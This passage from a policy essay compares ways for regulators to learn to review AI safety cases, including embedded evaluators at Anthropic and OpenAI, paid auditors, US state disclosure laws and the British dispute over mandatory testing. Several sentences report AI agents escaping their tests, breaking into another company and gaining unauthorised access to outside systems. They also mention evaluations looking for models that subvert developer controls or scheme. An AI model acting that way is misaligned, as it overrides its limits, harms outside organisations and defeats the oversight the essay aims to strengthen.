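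A partial reply is that comparing takes less skill than judging. An official can notice that two companies count refusals differently without knowing which is right, and can ask both to explain. The companies' experts can then criticise one another's answers. The two tests in the three-round design also measure the regulator's skill instead of assuming it. But somebody has to run those tests honestly, and a regulator has an interest in passing them. This is another reason to give the job to a separate body, as all five of the American programmes did.

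Companies may also refuse to share their failures. Norwegian firms held theirs back even though they were learning to prevent leaks that could kill their own workers, and AI companies have more valuable secrets. American airlines found a way around a similar problem. Since 1997, their employees have been able to report breaches of procedure that nobody else would have noticed, with an assurance of leniency. A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the aviation regulator then agrees on what to do. If they can't agree, the regulator decides.

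In one case, an AI company has already learned from another's failure. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But OpenAI could hardly have kept its failure quiet, because its agents had broken into another company. A reporting rule would matter most for failures that stay inside one company. For those, a regulator would probably need to treat companies that report leniently and penalise companies that conceal.

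Finally, provisional rules may deter investment, because a company that doesn't know next year's requirements can't plan for them. This is a serious problem for someone building an oil platform that will last 30 years, but less so for the developer of a model that will be replaced within months, possibly before the rules change. Datacentres and safety teams are longer commitments, though, and a small company may not be able to afford to rewrite its procedures twice a year. The regulator could help by announcing each change one round ahead and by changing only what a safety case must contain, while keeping the filing procedure and deadlines fixed.

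## Building assurance skills without a safety case mandate

A legislature still has to pass provisional rules. By late 2026, testers, outside evaluators and state officials were already learning to judge frontier models without such rules, but this work often does not train the officials who would have to review safety cases.

### Voluntary testing by government institutes

Government institutes that test models before release learn to draw out a model's abilities and to tell a strong test from a weak one. Some companies have cooperated. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch.

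Testers learn what a model does in their own trials, but not why its developer thinks it is safe enough. In the invented example of the code-writing model, testers might have found the five successful break-ins and still missed that the subclaims didn't support the top claim.

Building these skills also depends on companies giving testers access to their models. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that in 2024 the British institute could not get some developers' models before release, although pre-release testing was a main part of its job. A Commons committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. When a company refuses, its model goes untested and the testers lose practice, quite possibly on a model the company had reasons not to show them.

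A safety case mandate would always give officials the developer's reasoning. But a requirement only to file the case wouldn't give them access to the model, so they would still need testers to check the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can question its staff. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company cannot veto what they publish.

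A recent METR assessment gives an idea of what evaluators can learn from close access to an AI company. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, studied the company's measurements from training, and could question researchers about both. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

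The evaluators also had to weigh evidence of very uneven quality. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Reviewers of safety cases must also judge how little one number implies about another. Outsiders can't practise this on the same evidence because of Anthropic's redactions, but METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

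On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The specific terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

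| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), some unreleased; training data; monitoring records; researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. To publish what employees said, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof |
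| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rights to redact and to ask for delay |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw reasoning; past transcripts; safety case documentation | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
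| Goodfire | Analyses the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |

Transluce's staff will therefore read safety case documents, as officials would under a filing requirement. They take no payment from OpenAI. They can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions. The independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive their full findings. However, OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends. The public will also hear nothing about the internal-only models, and has no other way to learn about them.

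OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot, since nobody forced it to, but thinks the pilot breaks Altman's promise.

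By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were openly in dispute. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo can at least explain those limits in public.

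Embedding probably teaches each person more than any other arrangement. Six people working for four months put in 24 person-months, six times what the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took. But it teaches few people, and they don't work for a government. Officials may still pick up some of the skill, since METR gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

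The companies' fear of leaks could also limit what evaluators learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. The ban on working at two labs at once would prevent the kind of comparison that let Britain's offshore reviewers see which gaps the whole industry shared. METR managed some comparison in its early 2026 pilot, when it put four developers through the same process within a month, with access to their most capable internal models.

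A mandate could let a government choose the reviewers, and it would prevent a company from narrowing their task halfway through. But it would probably not get officials as close to the engineers as the six people from METR are.

### A market for auditors

Far more people could learn assurance work if companies paid for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

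A firm paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Anthropic says evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also admits that its current arrangement isn't ideal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

Payment also affects what auditors learn. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so an auditor who wants another contract may learn mainly what clients will accept. If one firm finds twice as many serious flaws as its rival, a developer with a launch date has a reason to hire the rival. Britain's railways had a similar conflict of interest when Railtrack reviewed its own customers' safety cases.

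A legal requirement would give auditors steady work, and a regulator could remove much of their conflict of interest by assigning them to developers and paying them from an industry-wide levy. But auditors who had trained staff and built tools around a weak first standard would have a financial interest in keeping it, and would probably join developers in opposing a stricter one.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

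California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

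*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains the reasoning behind it. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. Lawmakers began by collecting evidence for later laws because rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed.

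Having developers summarise their tests is close to requiring them to file safety cases, and the reasons for doing it are the same. The main difference is that a summary doesn't have to explain why the results show that the model is safe enough, so officials get little practice in judging whether evidence supports a conclusion.

In the year after the law passed, some risks that had been hypothetical became real. Models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Ziosi still wants California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both are needed for verification, which suggests that the state has so far been better at obtaining documents than at checking them. According to Ziosi, the state also has no plan yet for AI that fully automates AI research.

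Basic questions were still open in November, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. The Carnegie report predicts that the first answers will shape how California manages these risks for years. That is a reason to choose them carefully, but it also means they could become entrenched.

The report's list of contributors hints that the state may also have to compete with AI companies for skilled people. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had gone to work for the Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend in the labour market.

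New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, which combine published safety policies with incident reporting. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Because the frameworks are similar, officials in the three states may end up reading much the same documents, and could easily compare their objections. If any one of the states required a safety case and could share it, officials in all three would also have the developer's argument that its system is safe, which the current documents lack.

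### Past incidents and old models

Investigators study something that has already gone wrong, while reviewers rarely find out whether their judgments were right. For example, METR briefly investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated during the break-in at Hugging Face. A document written before the test could only have predicted what the agents would do.

But investigators learn about one failure at a time, and only after the damage. They would learn more if the developer had already written down why it expected the test environment to hold, because they could then trace the failure to a particular subclaim and see whether any reviewer had doubted it. A filing requirement would create that record. Without it, investigators have to reconstruct what the company believed, partly from people who now have reason to remember it differently.

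Reviewers can also practise on models that are already in use. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report came close to this, because no release depended on the verdict. It was still realistic practice, since METR read unredacted drafts and asked, in writing and in conversation, for additional private evidence about the arguments in them.

Older models would make better training material because trainees could check some of the claims made about them. Suppose a company argued in 2024 that a year of better prompting would not give its model a certain capability. A regulator could ask trainees how likely this claim was to be true, then test the old model with current tools. A trainee who is 90% sure of each of 20 such claims should expect about two to fail. If eight fail, the trainee learns in a few weeks to be less confident, which might take years to learn from real reviews.

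The regulator would first have to find the claims, and few companies wrote explicit safety arguments in 2024. Some trainees would also remember how the models turned out. The exercise wouldn't help with scheming, since running an old model again can't settle whether it was hiding something. A filing requirement would provide more material, because the regulator could use the arguments companies file this year in next year's exercises.

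### The British dispute

In Britain, Parliament and the government disagree about how much voluntary arrangements can achieve. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. It had gained powers to make AI safety regulations, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. Instead, it had held summits, set up the AI Security Institute and, after incidents that summer, announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

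Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for a regulator with legal powers and identified ten gaps in the British system. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no duty to produce safety evidence before release and no power to halt a deployment. The other gaps concern internal use, incident reporting, models whose release can't be undone, liability and whistleblowers.

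The committee values the institute's work but objects that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will provide a model before release or disclose an incident. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. This last point matters most for the argument about skills, because officials who have learned to find a fatal flaw can currently only tell the company about it.

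The committee also makes an economic argument. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and says people won't adopt AI they don't trust.

In December the business secretary rejected mandatory testing. Ministers had also argued that AI needs public trust. Kanishka Narayan told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the country would benefit from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it. So both sides want people to trust AI, but they disagree about whether that requires a law.

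The committee's own report contains some of the best support for a voluntary approach. The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible, and accepts that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's reach. A company facing compulsory tests might keep a model out of Britain, and the institute would then lose access that it now gets by asking. This threat is more believable from a firm with a few British users than from one that sells to half the country's banks, because the second has more British business to lose.

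A government that refuses to make testing compulsory could still require safety cases. This would be a smaller step, since a company can file a safety case without handing over its model, and it would partly fill the gap in safety evidence before release. The institute could comment on the safety cases it received and keep testing models by agreement. But officials who could not test a model would have to take much of the company's evidence on trust.

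### Alternatives and mandates compared

The entries in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured how much reviewers learn under any of these arrangements. They assume that a mandate covers every major release and comes with follow-up reports.

| Route | Access | Repetition | Feedback | Independence | Risk of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | The model, if the company agrees | Whenever companies agree | Good on abilities, poor on arguments | High, though testers need the company's goodwill | Low |
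| Embedded evaluators | Deep, within limits the company sets | Constant while the agreement lasts | Frequent, from staff and internal records | Mixed; companies choose evaluators and can redact | Moderate; first contracts may become the model for later ones |
| Disclosure laws | Summaries of assessments | Every major release | Incident reports, but few tested arguments | High | Moderate |
| Paid audit | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially high | Depends on the contract | Low if the client chooses and pays | High |
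| Incident investigation | Potentially deep, but only after a failure | Irregular | Very good on that failure | Depends on who investigates | Low |
| Mock reviews | Old models and documents | As often as the regulator likes | Good where trainees can check the claims | High | Low |
| Filing requirement | The full argument, but not necessarily the model | Every major release | Later results, but no exchange with the developer | High | Moderate; companies copy whatever draws no objection |
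| Advisory review | The argument and the developer's answers | Every major release | Replies to comments, then later results | High | Moderate; comments become precedents |
| Approval requirement | Strongest, since the company needs a yes | Every major release | Later results, but never for the models it keeps off the market | High in law, with heavy pressure to approve | High; every acceptance is a precedent |
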